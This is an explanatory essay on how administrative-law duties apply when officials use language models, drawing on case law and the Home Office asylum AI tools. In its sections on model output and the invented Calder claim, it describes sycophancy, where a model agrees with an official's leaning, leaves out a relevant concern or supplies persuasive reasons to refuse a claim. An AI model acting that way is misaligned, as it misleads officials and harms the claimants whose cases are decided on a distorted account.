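# Independent judgment in administrative law when officials consult AI

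## What does the law ask of an official who decides, and what changes when the official consults an AI?

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers. Much of it concerns decisions that an official makes about one person, such as whether to grant a visa, pay a benefit or keep a prisoner in segregation. Some officials now make these decisions with help from a language model, an AI system that generates text in response to a request. The model may summarize the case papers, write the letter or propose a decision, but a person still signs. Nobody designed the law for this arrangement. *AI as "Arbitrary" Intelligence* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) observes that American legal scholars writing about reasoned decision-making have assumed that the decision-makers under review are human.

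### Discretion and judicial review

Where a statute provides that a department "shall" do something, the department generally has to do it. The word "may" usually means the official has discretion, a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the UK Government Legal Department's lay guide for civil servants, explains that two reasonable people can reach different conclusions on the same facts and both act lawfully.

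Courts enforce the limits of an official's discretion through judicial review. A reviewing court examines whether the official made the decision lawfully, not whether the court would have decided the same way. Preston (2006), in *Judicial review of illegality and irrationality of administrative decisions in Australia*, described the fundamental purpose of review as ensuring that officials use powers for the purpose, and in the manner, that the law intended. A court that finds an error will usually quash the decision, treating it as if it had never existed, and send the matter back to the official.

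In an English case, an official refused a man named Naidu a business visitor visa on the ground that his application contained a false document. Naidu applied again with substantial new material, but the second refusal relied on the first and did not mention that material. The Court of Appeal held the second refusal irrational. The error was deciding the new application automatically, and it would have been an error even if Naidu should not have received a visa. However, courts in England and Wales must now refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would have been much the same without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one.

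### Four duties and their reasons

The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) lists the main common-law grounds for challenging a decision, from unlawful delegation to proportionality. Four duties behind those grounds matter most when an official consults a language model.

The official must decide personally. That rules out letting someone else exercise the power (unlawful delegation), adopting someone else's decision instead of making one's own (acting under dictation), and applying a rule or policy without considering exceptions (fettering). Civil servants may act in a minister's name, but even then the Government Legal Department warns against rubber-stamping a recommendation and calls for "a genuine application of the mind and a conscious choice".

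The official must also keep an open mind, which means having no stake in the result and not settling the answer before considering the case. Even without proof of actual bias, English courts set aside a decision if a fair-minded observer would see a real possibility of bias. An official who has already ruled against a benefit claimant may therefore have to pass the new claim to a colleague.

Relevant considerations are the matters that the law requires an official to take into account. The statute identifies some of them, and others are so obviously material that no reasonable official would leave them out. The official judges how much weight each one deserves, and may give it none.

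Finally, the official may have to give reasons. English law has no general duty to do so, but statutes, fairness and human rights law often require it, and an official who faces judicial review will have to explain the decision in any case. Where the duty exists, the reasons must let the person affected and a court understand the decision.

Each of these legal requirements has a purpose, even if a quicker process might get most cases right. A legislature that gives a power to a particular office has chosen who will answer for its use, and that choice means little if the decision is really made elsewhere. The rule against bias protects the hearing, because representations can't influence an official who has stopped listening. The duty to take account of relevant considerations ties the power to the purpose for which the legislature granted it. Reasons let the losing party see whether there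 is anything to challenge, and writing them can show the official that a case is weak before anyone else sees it. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, ties reasons to accountability, which he takes literally as the giving of an account. Speed is also a legitimate aim. A claimant who waits a year for a benefit has a grievance too, and *Right First Time*, the Scottish Government's guide for public authorities, asks decision-makers to be efficient as well as fair.

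Legal systems differ in what they call these duties and where they find them. Judges in the United Kingdom developed most of them case by case, and courts in Canada and India built on the same common law. Australia added a statute, the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977, which lets a person seek court review of a decision, the conduct leading up to it or a failure to decide. For federal agencies in the United States, the main source is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which directs courts to set aside "arbitrary" and "capricious" action. The Supreme Court reads it as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data and explain how the facts led to its choice. Pasquale points out that American law emphasizes explanation, while Australian judges look for active consideration. He reports Yee-Fui Ng's finding that American law has no doctrine against fettering. American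 law also offers little protection against a closed mind. A challenger must give clear and convincing proof of an "unalterably closed mind", and Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has met this test, according to *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, their essay about rulemaking on the blog *Notice & Comment*. In the European Union, the Charter of Fundamental Rights contains a right to good administration, which includes an obligation to give reasons. Data protection law separately restricts decisions made solely by automated means, but this restriction doesn't cover decisions that a human really makes with a model's help. Covilla's *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* finds that neither EU, American nor Spanish rules prohibit AI in discretionary decisions, but argues that the duty of care, reason-giving and judicial review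 all need adapting to it.

### How a language model produces an answer

A user types a request, called a prompt, and the model returns text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages in which developers prepare a model to do this. In pre-training, they train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next word, or part of a word. In post-training, they refine it for use, in part by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. Given a prompt, the model generates its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and the text generated so far. Many systems now also generate intermediate reasoning steps before they answer, and some first retrieve passages from a database, such as a database of a department's own policies.

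In October 2025 the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales stated in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) that a public chatbot returns the most likely combination of words, which may not be the most accurate answer. This describes the mechanism fairly but is a poor guide to how good the answers can be. The judiciary also called the chatbots' legal analysis unconvincing, a judgment that quickly became dated. A few months later Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems matched or exceeded experts on standardised tests in a range of subjects, including undergraduate law examinations, though they still sometimes gave false information and failed at some basic tasks. This mixture is awkward for an official, because people are less alert to errors from such a tool than from one that is usually wrong.

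The AI's answer depends on how the official frames the request, including its assumptions, wording and choice of facts. For example, asking "Why does this claimant fail the test?" instead of "Does this claimant meet the test?" presupposes a decision against the claimant.

An AI can mislead an official through hallucination or sycophancy. A hallucination is output that presents invented facts or sources as real, such as a court case that does not exist. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user's view at the expense of accuracy. The definition in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) includes beliefs that the user only implies. Agreement is appropriate when the official is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, where the situation called for correction,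 qualification or resistance, and counts the omission of a relevant concern as one of its forms. Sycophancy may be harder for a careful official to catch, because an invented case can be exposed by looking it up, whereas a sycophantic answer can consist entirely of true sentences.

### One claim and five uses

The claimant and the benefit in this example are invented. Ruth Calder is 51 and has multiple sclerosis that flares up and subsides. She applies for a mobility supplement, which under the statute the department "may" pay to people whose condition seriously limits how far they can walk. Under departmental policy, people who can walk more than 200 metres do not usually qualify, but the policy allows exceptions for conditions that vary from day to day. (Many real benefits leave an official less choice about whether to pay and more about whether the claimant meets a loosely worded test.)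 Calder's file is 140 pages long. An assessor who met her once, on a good day, recorded that she walked 250 metres. In a diary that starts on page 88, her sister wrote that walking that far puts Calder in bed for two days.

The official can use a language model on this claim to search policy, summarise the file, draft reasons, classify the case or recommend an outcome. Each use tends to influence the result more than the one before. The order is rough, because an unchecked summary can influence the result more than a recommendation the official checks, and a single prompt can combine several uses.

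The first use is searching policy. An official asks what walking distance the policy sets, and the model correctly answers 200 metres but omits the exception. An official who relies on that answer alone will treat the limit as absolute, which is fettering, even if unintended. Even this modest use therefore bears on the duty to decide personally and the duty to consider relevant material. But the danger is easy to contain, because the official can open the policy, and a tool that retrieves the passage can show its source. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary similarly advises judges that, in legal research, a chatbot may help them recall material they would recognise as correct but is a poor way to find anything they cannot verify.

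Next the official asks for a summary of the file. The summary accurately reports the diagnosis, the assessor's visit and the 250 metres, and adds that a relative has written in support. But it omits what the diary records, which is the best evidence that Calder falls within the exception. This puts the official at risk of breaching the duty to consider relevant material. Ascher and Lewis note that a model can take in only a limited amount of text at one time and may struggle with long documents. Checking a summary also takes more work than checking a policy search, because the official has to read the file to learn what was left out, which the summary was meant to avoid. Officials relied on summaries by human assistants long before AI, and courts accept the practice within limits.

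Suppose instead that the official reads the file, hurries through the diary and leans towards refusal. The official asks the AI for reasons to refuse the claim, given that the claimant can walk 250 metres. The AI produces a page of orderly prose, including a paragraph explaining that the diary deserves little weight because the sister has no medical training. The official had never considered that point. If the official sends the letter unchanged, Calder will receive an explanation that played no part in the decision, which may breach the duty to give reasons. The official also risks failing to keep an open mind, because the prompt turned a leaning into a premise, which a sycophantic model will not question. A persuasive draft is also weak evidence that the decision is sound. Another contributor to *Notice & Comment* describes asking ChatGPT about the American air quality standard for ozone,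 a subject on which there is already plenty of text online. ChatGPT proposed a figure and gave plausible-sounding reasons for it. The contributor concludes that an agency head could not lawfully base a new standard on those answers alone.

Classification happens earlier in a claim, often before any official has opened the file. A model reads Calder's form and labels it "stable condition, over the limit, routine". The label sends her claim to a queue in which officials spend ten minutes on each case and seldom write to the claimant's doctor. Although nobody has told the official to refuse, the official opens the file expecting a refusal, and nobody requests the evidence that might change that expectation. This threatens the official's open mind first, and soon after, the consideration of relevant material. If the label also determines which policy applies, the tool has made part of the decision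 that the statute gave to the official. Classification ranks above drafting here because drafting at least follows some human thought about the case.

In the fifth use, the model recommends that the official refuse the application and gives reasons. The duty to decide personally is now directly at issue, and the other three duties depend on what the official does next. An official who goes back to the diary, tests the recommendation against it and still agrees has a good claim to have decided, but one who signs because the system is usually right looks much like the rubber-stamper the Government Legal Department had in mind. Nevada has planned a system of this kind for disputes over unemployment benefit. According to the reports that Pasquale collects, the state expected it to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The model uses hearing transcripts and documents to recommend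 that the state approve, deny or modify the claim, and at least one human referee reviews each recommendation. A referee who agrees only has to sign, while one who disagrees has to revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. This procedure encourages referees to agree regardless of how good the model is.

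## When does following an AI's answer mean that the official has not decided?

A Nevada referee who signs a model's recommendation has not necessarily made a decision in law. The question is older than language models, because officials have long signed other people's conclusions, and courts answer it mainly through the rules against fettering, dictation and unlawful delegation. None of the leading cases involves AI, so they apply to a chatbot only by analogy, and the analogy is stronger in some situations than in others.

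### Policies that an agency has adopted

An agency can refuse every application of a certain kind and still be exercising its discretion, if it is willing to listen to new arguments. An Act of 1966 provided that the Board of Trade "may" pay grants towards new industrial plant, and the Board had a rule against grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million in three years on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. It argued that an authority with a discretion could not bind itself with such a rule. In *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He said a large authority that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly have a precise policy, and may apply it if the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something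 new to say". The £25 limit could stand because officials had carefully considered the company's arguments.

Maple Lodge Farms, a Canadian poultry processor, wanted permits to import four million pounds of live chicken. It relied on the government's announcement that it would normally issue permits when a marketing agency could not find chickens in Canada. The agency found none, but the minister refused the permits. The company lost in the Federal Court of Appeal, in *Maple Lodge Farms Limited v. Government of Canada* (1980), and in the Supreme Court of Canada in 1982. The Supreme Court held that a minister may announce guidelines for using a discretion but cannot treat them as binding and exclude other valid reasons.

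In *Stemijon Investments Ltd. v. The Attorney General of Canada* (2011), an official treated guidelines as the limit of a statutory power. Six companies had filed a tax form late four years in a row and asked the Minister of National Revenue to waive the penalties and interest. The statute allowed the minister to do so and listed no grounds. A departmental circular described three situations that would justify relief: extraordinary circumstances, delay or error by the tax agency, and inability to pay. The minister's delegate refused most of the relief in a letter that considered only those situations and ignored some of the companies' explanations. The Federal Court of Appeal held that the decision was unreasonable because the delegate had fettered the minister's discretion. The delegate later claimed in an affidavit to have relied on the statute too, but the court gave this no weight. The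 companies still lost because their excuses could not have succeeded under any approach, but the court refused to award the government its costs.

The delegate did not know, or gave no sign of knowing, that the power was wider than the circular. An official who learns the policy from a chatbot can easily make the same mistake, since a fluent answer that lists three situations gives no hint of a fourth. Visa applicants in Canada have already argued that Chinook, an older processing tool, fettered officers' discretion. Justice Stratas thought that perhaps a few more lines in the 33-line letter would have been enough. That test was sensible when a person had to think of those lines. But a language model can add a sentence about the full breadth of the discretion to every letter it drafts, so such a sentence is now much weaker evidence that the official has thought about it.

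### Rules that nobody adopted

*British Oxygen* protects a policy that someone in the authority has chosen. A chatbot can introduce other kinds of rules. The agency or its supplier usually gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that accompanies every user's request. The model also follows patterns it learned in training, which nobody wrote as instructions.

A hypothetical agency may waive recovery of an overpaid benefit if repayment would cause "hardship". Its AI tool consistently treats hardship as inability to pay for this month's rent or food. If senior officials chose that test and had it written into the system prompt, it is an ordinary policy, lawful as long as it fits the statute and the officer remains free to make exceptions. But a contractor may instead have written the test while setting up the tool, or the model may have learned it from documents about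 another country's benefits.

These last possibilities fit badly with the passage that Lord Reid approved from an older case about the Port of London, in which a tribunal adopts a policy for legitimate reasons, tells the applicant what it is, and then hears why this case might be exceptional. Someone in the authority has to do each of those things. When a test comes from training data, nobody has reasons for it or can tell the applicant about it, so the applicant cannot argue for changing it. It may also shift when the supplier updates the model. The problem is sharper under *Stemijon*, where the court reasoned that officials cannot cut down a discretion because only Parliament and its authorised delegates can rewrite the law. On that reasoning, a supplier's instruction cannot cut down a discretion, since even a minister's own circular cannot.

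Still, officials have always picked up rules of thumb from predecessors and previous jobs. An officer who considers a particular claimant's circumstances and concludes that the rent-and-food test is right for that case has not fettered their discretion, wherever the test came from. But the agency cannot defend a run of identical refusals as the consistent application of its policy if it had no such policy. If it has published a more generous one, the claimant can also complain that the agency did not apply it. Lord Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers by a justice of the UK Supreme Court, notes that the court has sometimes recognised a right to have an application determined under the policy the state has adopted. And if "hardship" has a legal meaning, an officer who follows a tool's mistaken definition has made an error of law, whether or not they also fettered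 their discretion.

### Handing the decision to someone else

In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The housing minister, who had to decide its planning appeal, followed a policy of not releasing such land for mineral working if the agriculture minister objected. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister dismissed the appeal. The High Court quashed the decision. The housing minister could consult his colleague and give the objection great weight, but he had treated it as conclusive, and Parliament had not given the agriculture minister the power to decide planning appeals.

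Lawyers call the housing minister's error in *Lavender* acting under dictation, although the agriculture minister had not ordered anyone to do anything. The housing minister was at fault because he treated the agriculture minister's objection as decisive. The doctrine therefore applies quite easily to a chatbot, even though a chatbot has no authority over anyone. A manager who tells staff to refuse a waiver unless the tool finds hardship makes the same error, even if a person signs each letter. Nevada's arrangement is less clear-cut because a court would have to judge whether the extra work of disagreeing with the tool left the state's referees a real choice.

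Delegation raises the question of who may decide. During the Second World War, an assistant secretary at the Ministry of Works signed a notice requisitioning a food manufacturer's factory. The company objected that the regulations gave this power to the Commissioners of Works, who had not considered the matter themselves. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. Ministers have too many functions to perform each one personally, so an authorised official's decision counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

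Sales warns that nobody can assume that the *Carltona* principle extends from officials to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine. He thinks the issue may not be significant where an active human decision-maker uses AI as an aid. That seems right, but it depends on the decision-maker being active. Suppose a minister signs, without much thought, a case that an authorised official has examined thoroughly. Under *Carltona* the decision may well stand, because the official could have made it. If an official signs without thought a case that only a model has examined, no authorised person's work can save the decision, so the inattentive signature is riskier for the agency.

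### How much thought a decision needs

Some powers cannot be delegated, even to a civil servant. Section 501(3) of Australia's Migration Act lets the immigration minister cancel a visa in the national interest without first hearing from the visa holder, but only the minister personally may use this power. On 14 December 2016 the Federal Court set aside the minister's cancellation of Tomasi Taulahi's and Helder Carrascalao's visas and ordered the men's immediate release. They had lived in Australia for about 25 and 41 years, respectively. About four hours after the court's orders, while both men were still in detention, the minister cancelled their visas again.

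In *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), the Federal Court set aside two visa cancellations that the minister had decided in one evening. A passage from a later judgment, *Folau v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), reproduced by the news site Crikey, uses the movement of papers between offices to work out how long he had. He had at most 30 minutes for the Taulahi material and, if he took the files in turn, 13 minutes for the other. The minister argued that he could rely on his department's summaries and already knew both cases, but he gave no evidence about what he had read. Justice Collier explained in *Folau* that 43 minutes was clearly too little for the "active intellectual process" that a personal decision on that much material required.

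This does not mean that an official must spend a fixed number of minutes on a decision. In *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), the same minister had cancelled a visa 11 minutes after learning that a court had undone his previous attempt. The brief of about 130 pages had reached his desk an hour earlier, so the parties argued about whether he had spent only those 11 minutes on it. The Full Court quashed the cancellation. An official who finishes a complicated claim in five minutes with a model's help would face a similar argument. Answering that the software had done the reading would resemble what this minister said about his department's summaries.

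In these cases the lack of thought helped the people affected, but in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) it defeated one man's case. Joseph Pintarich owed about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest, and his accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to cancel the interest. After some telephone calls, an officer entered details into a template system, which generated and sent a letter. In it, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a figure described as including the interest, by 30 January 2015. The officer did not read the letter before it went out and later could not explain how the sentence about interest had got there. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid in full. In 2016 the office cancelled only a small part of the interest. He argued that the office had already decided the matter in 2014.

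All three judges agreed that, on its natural reading, the letter accepted the lump sum as full payment, but the majority held that there had been no decision about the interest. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), the majority reasoned that nobody had gone through a mental process to reach a conclusion. On this view, a decision generally needs both a conclusion in someone's mind and an outward act that expresses it, and the letter was only the outward act.

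Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that human thought usually comes before a decision, but wrote that this expectation "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer's conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the outward act as a decision. To him, the officer was like someone who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. If agencies could disown such letters by pointing to what their staff had privately intended, nobody could safely rely on one. Kerr also doubted the majority's view that the situation was unlikely to arise very often, because human and automated work already depended so much on each other. The High Court refused permission for a further appeal in October 2018 (The Tax Institute, 2018).

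Generative AI makes Kerr's doubt look well founded. Suppose an officer asks a model for a letter postponing a waiver request, the model drafts one that grants it, and the officer sends it unread. On the majority's approach, the agency can probably take the waiver back. If the unread letter is a refusal, the same approach implies that the request is still undecided, so the claimant can only go to court to get a decision. Kerr's approach separates two questions that the majority's tends to merge, whether a decision exists and whether the official made it properly. Under it, both letters would be decisions, and a court could set aside the refusal for lack of real consideration. This would sometimes hold agencies to a machine's mistakes at public expense, but an agency could still argue that its decision was invalid. Kerr pointed out that the tax office could have argued this about its letter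 and had chosen not to.

### Forty cases out of forty

Suppose one officer uses the hardship tool for 40 waiver requests and follows its reading of the rule every time. The officer refuses the last applicant, who argues that the officer simply adopts whatever the tool produces. How far does the officer's record of following the tool support that claim?

How much an unbroken run of agreement with the tool reveals about an officer depends on how often a careful officer would have disagreed. Suppose the tool's answer matches the one a careful officer would reach alone in 95% of cases, and the cases are independent. The careful officer would then agree 40 times in a row with a probability of 0.95^40, or about 13%. An officer who never thinks would agree every time, so the run is about eight times as likely from that officer. If the tool matches the careful officer in 99% of cases, the careful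 officer's chance of agreeing all 40 times rises to 67%, and the run is very weak evidence. At 90%, the chance falls to 1.5%. A court will seldom know which figure applies. This is a problem for applicants, because a perfect record of agreement reveals less about the officer when the tool is better.

A court would learn more from the difficult cases than from the total number in which the officer followed the tool. Perhaps 34 of the 40 applicants were either destitute or plainly comfortable, so that any sensible reading of "hardship" gave the same result. The other six could pay for rent and food only by borrowing from relatives or going without medicine. If a careful officer would have departed from the tool in half of such cases, the chance of such an officer following it in all six is 1 in 64.

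The court would also need to know who chose the rent-and-food test, whether the officer understood that hardship could take other forms, and whether the officer needed a manager's permission to disagree with the tool. If colleagues with the same tool and similar cases sometimes departed from its answers, this officer's unbroken run would need more explanation. Most importantly, the court would want to know what new material the last applicant put forward and how the officer dealt with it. Under *British Oxygen*, an officer who listened to that material and still refused is in a strong legal position, even after 39 identical results.

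The closest human parallel is *Folau*. The immigration minister's lawyers had not properly disputed that, for about 15 months, he signed every draft statement of reasons for visa refusals and cancellations without changing a word, so the court treated him as having admitted it. Folau's lawyers argued that the drafts could not all have happened to match the minister's own reasoning. Two of the three judges called the practice a cause for concern, but all three dismissed the appeal because Folau had not proved that the minister failed to consider his case. The officer with the tool is in a somewhat weaker position than the minister, who at least chose the outcome himself from a list of options. Even so, *Folau* suggests that a challenge based on a pattern will rarely succeed without evidence from the individual file. In *Stemijon*, by contrast, one letter was enough because it showed how the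 delegate understood the power.

### Advisers, templates and models

One objection is that officials have long relied on advisers and templates, and the courts have let them. The court in *Stemijon* found nothing inherently wrong with form letters. In *Bushell* (1980), a dispute about motorway schemes, the House of Lords held that a minister did not have to show objectors the departmental advice he received after the public inquiry closed, even though the department had since revised its method of estimating traffic. If a minister may decide with the help of a forecast that objectors had no chance to criticise, it is hard to see why a junior officer may not consult a chatbot.

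The usual reply is that a model is neither an accountable subordinate nor a published policy. A departmental adviser holds a post, and the minister can question the adviser about the advice and must answer for it in Parliament. Someone is responsible for a published policy, and applicants can read it and argue against it. A model will produce an explanation on request, but the explanation is newly generated text that may not describe how the model reached its answer.

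Much of this reply concerns how agencies now use models, which they could change. An agency could approve the tool's reading of "hardship", publish it and put a named official in charge of it. The tool would then be applying something very like an ordinary policy. But the agency cannot make the model an authorised decision-maker under *Carltona* without legislation. Kerr noted, for example, that Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 expressly lets a computer program make decisions that stand as the agency's own.

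The objection also overstates how lenient the courts have been with officials. The judges in *Folau* quoted an earlier judgment in which Justice Allsop considered a minister who signs a draft without thinking about it because its author is "known to be reliable". He suggested that this might amount to a failure to make the decision personally. So where the law requires a particular person to decide, having a reliable adviser does not excuse that person from thinking, whether the adviser is a human or a model. A model's accuracy is a good reason to consult it and to hesitate before disagreeing with it. If the model is better than the officials, that is a reason to ask the legislature to change who decides.

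### How far judicial review can stretch

Lord Sales has lectured twice on whether courts can deal with automated systems under existing law. He gave the first lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (Sales, 2024), at a conference in Prato, Italy, and the second to government lawyers in November 2025. The lectures are not binding, but they show how a serving Supreme Court judge approaches the subject. He is hopeful overall. He thinks judicial review already has some "ready-made tools" for automated systems, and that without tailored legislation the courts will have to adapt the rest case by case.

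Sales suggests in both lectures that relying on a system could be lawful where the human decision-maker can show meaningful oversight rather than a token gesture, the authority and competence to change the decision, and consideration of all the relevant data. This test applies the principle in *Lavender* to software. The officer with 40 agreements could pass it, but would need more evidence than the 40 signatures. Sales adds that the rule against fettering may sometimes limit AI to assisting, for example by flagging cases for closer human attention.

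He worries that automated systems apply rigid criteria uniformly and miss the particulars of a case. That worry fits older technology better. A language model can respond to a medical history or a sister's diary in a way that a decision tree cannot, so rigidity is less of a danger. The greater danger is a test like the rent-and-food rule, which can shape the model's answers without appearing in any document.

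In the 2024 lecture, Sales proposed that if an authority cannot explain how a system works when it makes or helps make a decision, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it to a human official to retake. The 2025 lecture does not include this proposal. Applied literally to language models, the proposal would cover many decisions, because nobody can fully explain why a large model produced a particular sentence. It would be more sensible to ask whether the official can justify the decision with reasons other than that the model recommended it.

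The later lecture also omits Sales's suggestion that courts could hold an authority responsible for everything decided by an automated system it chooses, so that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". Pintarich would have welcomed that principle, but it deals only with responsibility. An authority can be responsible for a machine's decision even if it had no power to let the machine make it. Sales argued in the same lecture that some public functions should not go to automated systems, just as some should not go to private contractors.

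In both lectures, Sales more modestly proposes that when there are signs of a systemic problem, courts should move the burden of explanation from the applicant to the authority, which has the information. In *Folau* the applicant lost because the burden stayed with him. The minister offered the court no explanation of how 15 months of drafts came to match his own thinking, and he would have had to give one if the burden had moved. Sales is more cautious about asking courts to strike down a whole system for its risk of unfairness, because they are poorly equipped to assess the statistics. If a court does find that a flawed system was used in thousands of past decisions, he expects it to look for an order that gives the authority time to repair an expensive and generally effective system instead of scrapping it.

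## May an official decide from an AI summary instead of the file?

The decision in *Carrascalao* depended partly on what a minister had read beyond his department's summaries, but the court did not forbid ministers to use summaries, which they cannot do the job without. Courts therefore worked out the legal consequences of omissions in summaries long before language models existed, and those consequences depend very little on who or what wrote the summary.

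### Summaries written by people

In the early 1980s Australia's Minister for Aboriginal Affairs had to decide whether to recommend a grant of land in the Northern Territory to Aboriginal claimants. Peko-Wallsend, a mining company, had found uranium there. The commissioner who inquired into the claim misunderstood where the deposit lay, partly because the company had been vague about it, and so understated what the company stood to lose. The company later wrote to the government to correct the mistake, but the officials who briefed the minister did not mention the correction, and he decided in favour of the grant without knowing about it.

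In *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986), the High Court of Australia held a minister's decision unlawful. Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read every paper and may rely on a summary, even one that omits something "insignificant or insubstantial". But a minister who relies entirely on a summary has not considered any material fact it omits. Justice Brennan said the summary must include the "salient facts", those so important that a minister who ignored them could not be said to have properly considered the matter.

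In the English case *R (National Association of Health Stores) v Department of Health* (2005), health food businesses challenged a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, which the government had imposed because of reports that it damaged the liver. They complained that the minister's briefing left out the views of an academic expert. The department replied that its officials knew about the expert, and that in law their knowledge was the minister's. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument. Under *Carltona* an official may decide in a minister's name, but if the minister decides, only the minister's own knowledge counts. Otherwise a minister who knew nothing about a subject could lawfully decide it as long as an official in the department was well informed. The businesses still lost, because the law did not oblige the minister to consider the missing material.

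American law on this question starts with *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a dispute over what traders could charge at the Kansas City stockyards. The traders alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had fixed their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that this, if true, denied them the full hearing required by statute. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but the Secretary did not have to attend the hearing. Subordinates could collect, sift and analyse the evidence, provided that the Secretary then considered and appraised it himself. When the case came back in 1938, the Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record and read the traders' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument. The Court set his order aside for another reason and declined to examine how much of the evidence he had read, which shows how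 hard this demanding duty is to enforce.

*Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977) concerns what officials must find out before they decide. A newly elected council in Greater Manchester wanted to keep its grammar schools. The education minister ordered it to carry on with its predecessor's plan to abolish them, because he thought the council could not sensibly select pupils in the few months before term. The House of Lords held that he had no proper basis for finding the council unreasonable. Lord Diplock said that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to obtain the information needed to answer it. English courts have since left officials to judge how much inquiry is enough, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiry sufficient.

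### When an omission makes the decision unlawful

These cases set a fairly clear test. An omission from a summary makes the decision unlawful if the law required the official to consider the missing matter, the official did not learn of it another way, and it could have affected the result. The decision can be unlawful even if the official was not careless, as in *Peko-Wallsend*, where the minister's only mistake was to trust his brief.

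In Ruth Calder's claim, the AI summary mentioned that a relative had written in support but left out what the diary recorded, which was the best evidence that she falls within the policy's exception. An official who refuses her on the summary alone has acted unlawfully. It would be lawful to refuse her after reading the diary and finding it unconvincing, because the official decides how much weight to give the evidence. There would also be no grounds for complaint if the summary had instead left out a second doctor's letter repeating the diagnosis.

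*Tameside* adds a separate ground that does depend on the official's conduct. Relying on a summary may be reasonable if the official has no cause to doubt it. It is harder to defend once the agency knows that a substantial share of its summaries are defective, or if the summary raises a question that a look at the file would answer, as "A relative has written in support" does.

A very accurate model reduces the number of decisions with a material omission and makes it more reasonable to rely on summaries in general, but its accuracy does not excuse an omission that does occur. The reasoning in *Health Stores* also rules out the argument that the model "considered" the whole file. If a well-informed civil servant's knowledge does not count as the minister's, text processed by a language model can hardly count as the caseworker's knowledge.

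The older cases on ministers' briefs are a little too generous as a guide to AI summaries. Gibbs excused ministers from reading everything because they have a whole department to run, but a caseworker's job is to read the file. If the caseworker reads only a summary, perhaps nobody has read the file, whereas in *Peko-Wallsend* someone in the department at least had the company's letters.

The second is that a department may use one model with one set of instructions on every claim, so the same mistake can recur across claims, whereas civil servants make different mistakes in different briefs. If the standard prompt includes no request for an applicant's reasons for reporting an assault late, those reasons may be missing from thousands of summaries, and each caseworker will see only the summaries for their own cases. But a department that looks for the mistake can fix it everywhere at once.

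### The Home Office's two tools

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses AI summaries on a large scale when deciding asylum claims. A caseworker has to judge whether an applicant has a well-founded fear of persecution, mainly from the applicant's interview and information about the country they fled. The Home Office has one AI tool for interviews and another for country information.

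Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that answers caseworkers' questions about a country by finding and summarising passages from the Home Office's country policy notes and its responses to earlier information requests. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o through a Microsoft cloud service. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published the report in October 2026 after a six-month investigation. All asylum decision-makers had the search tool from July 2025 and the summarisation tool from April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the error rates below are a poor guide to how a newer model would perform.

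The search tool adds a further layer between the caseworker and the evidence, because the country policy notes it summarises are already digests of reports by governments, journalists and charities. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language is not English brings extra risks of inaccuracy. An interpreter may already have left out a hesitation or chosen one of two possible words before the model processes the transcript.

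### What the 2024 pilot measured

According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the Home Office tested the summarisation tool in two decision-making units, in eight-week phases in May–June and September–October 2024. Sixty caseworkers used the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, with 15 in a comparison group each time. The Home Office tested the search tool in two other units between October and December, with 50 users and 30 caseworkers for comparison. It picked available units rather than ones that represented the whole service, and the caseworkers logged their own cases.

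| | Case summarisation | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged for comparison | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies used | 26 | 39 |
| Would continue using it | 65% | 54% |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

The survey percentages are less reliable than they look, because the 23% represents only six people and the 5% only two. A second survey of the summarisation tool's users drew only six replies, so the evaluators left it out. The more important finding is that only 42% of respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, although 77% said it helped them understand a case quickly.

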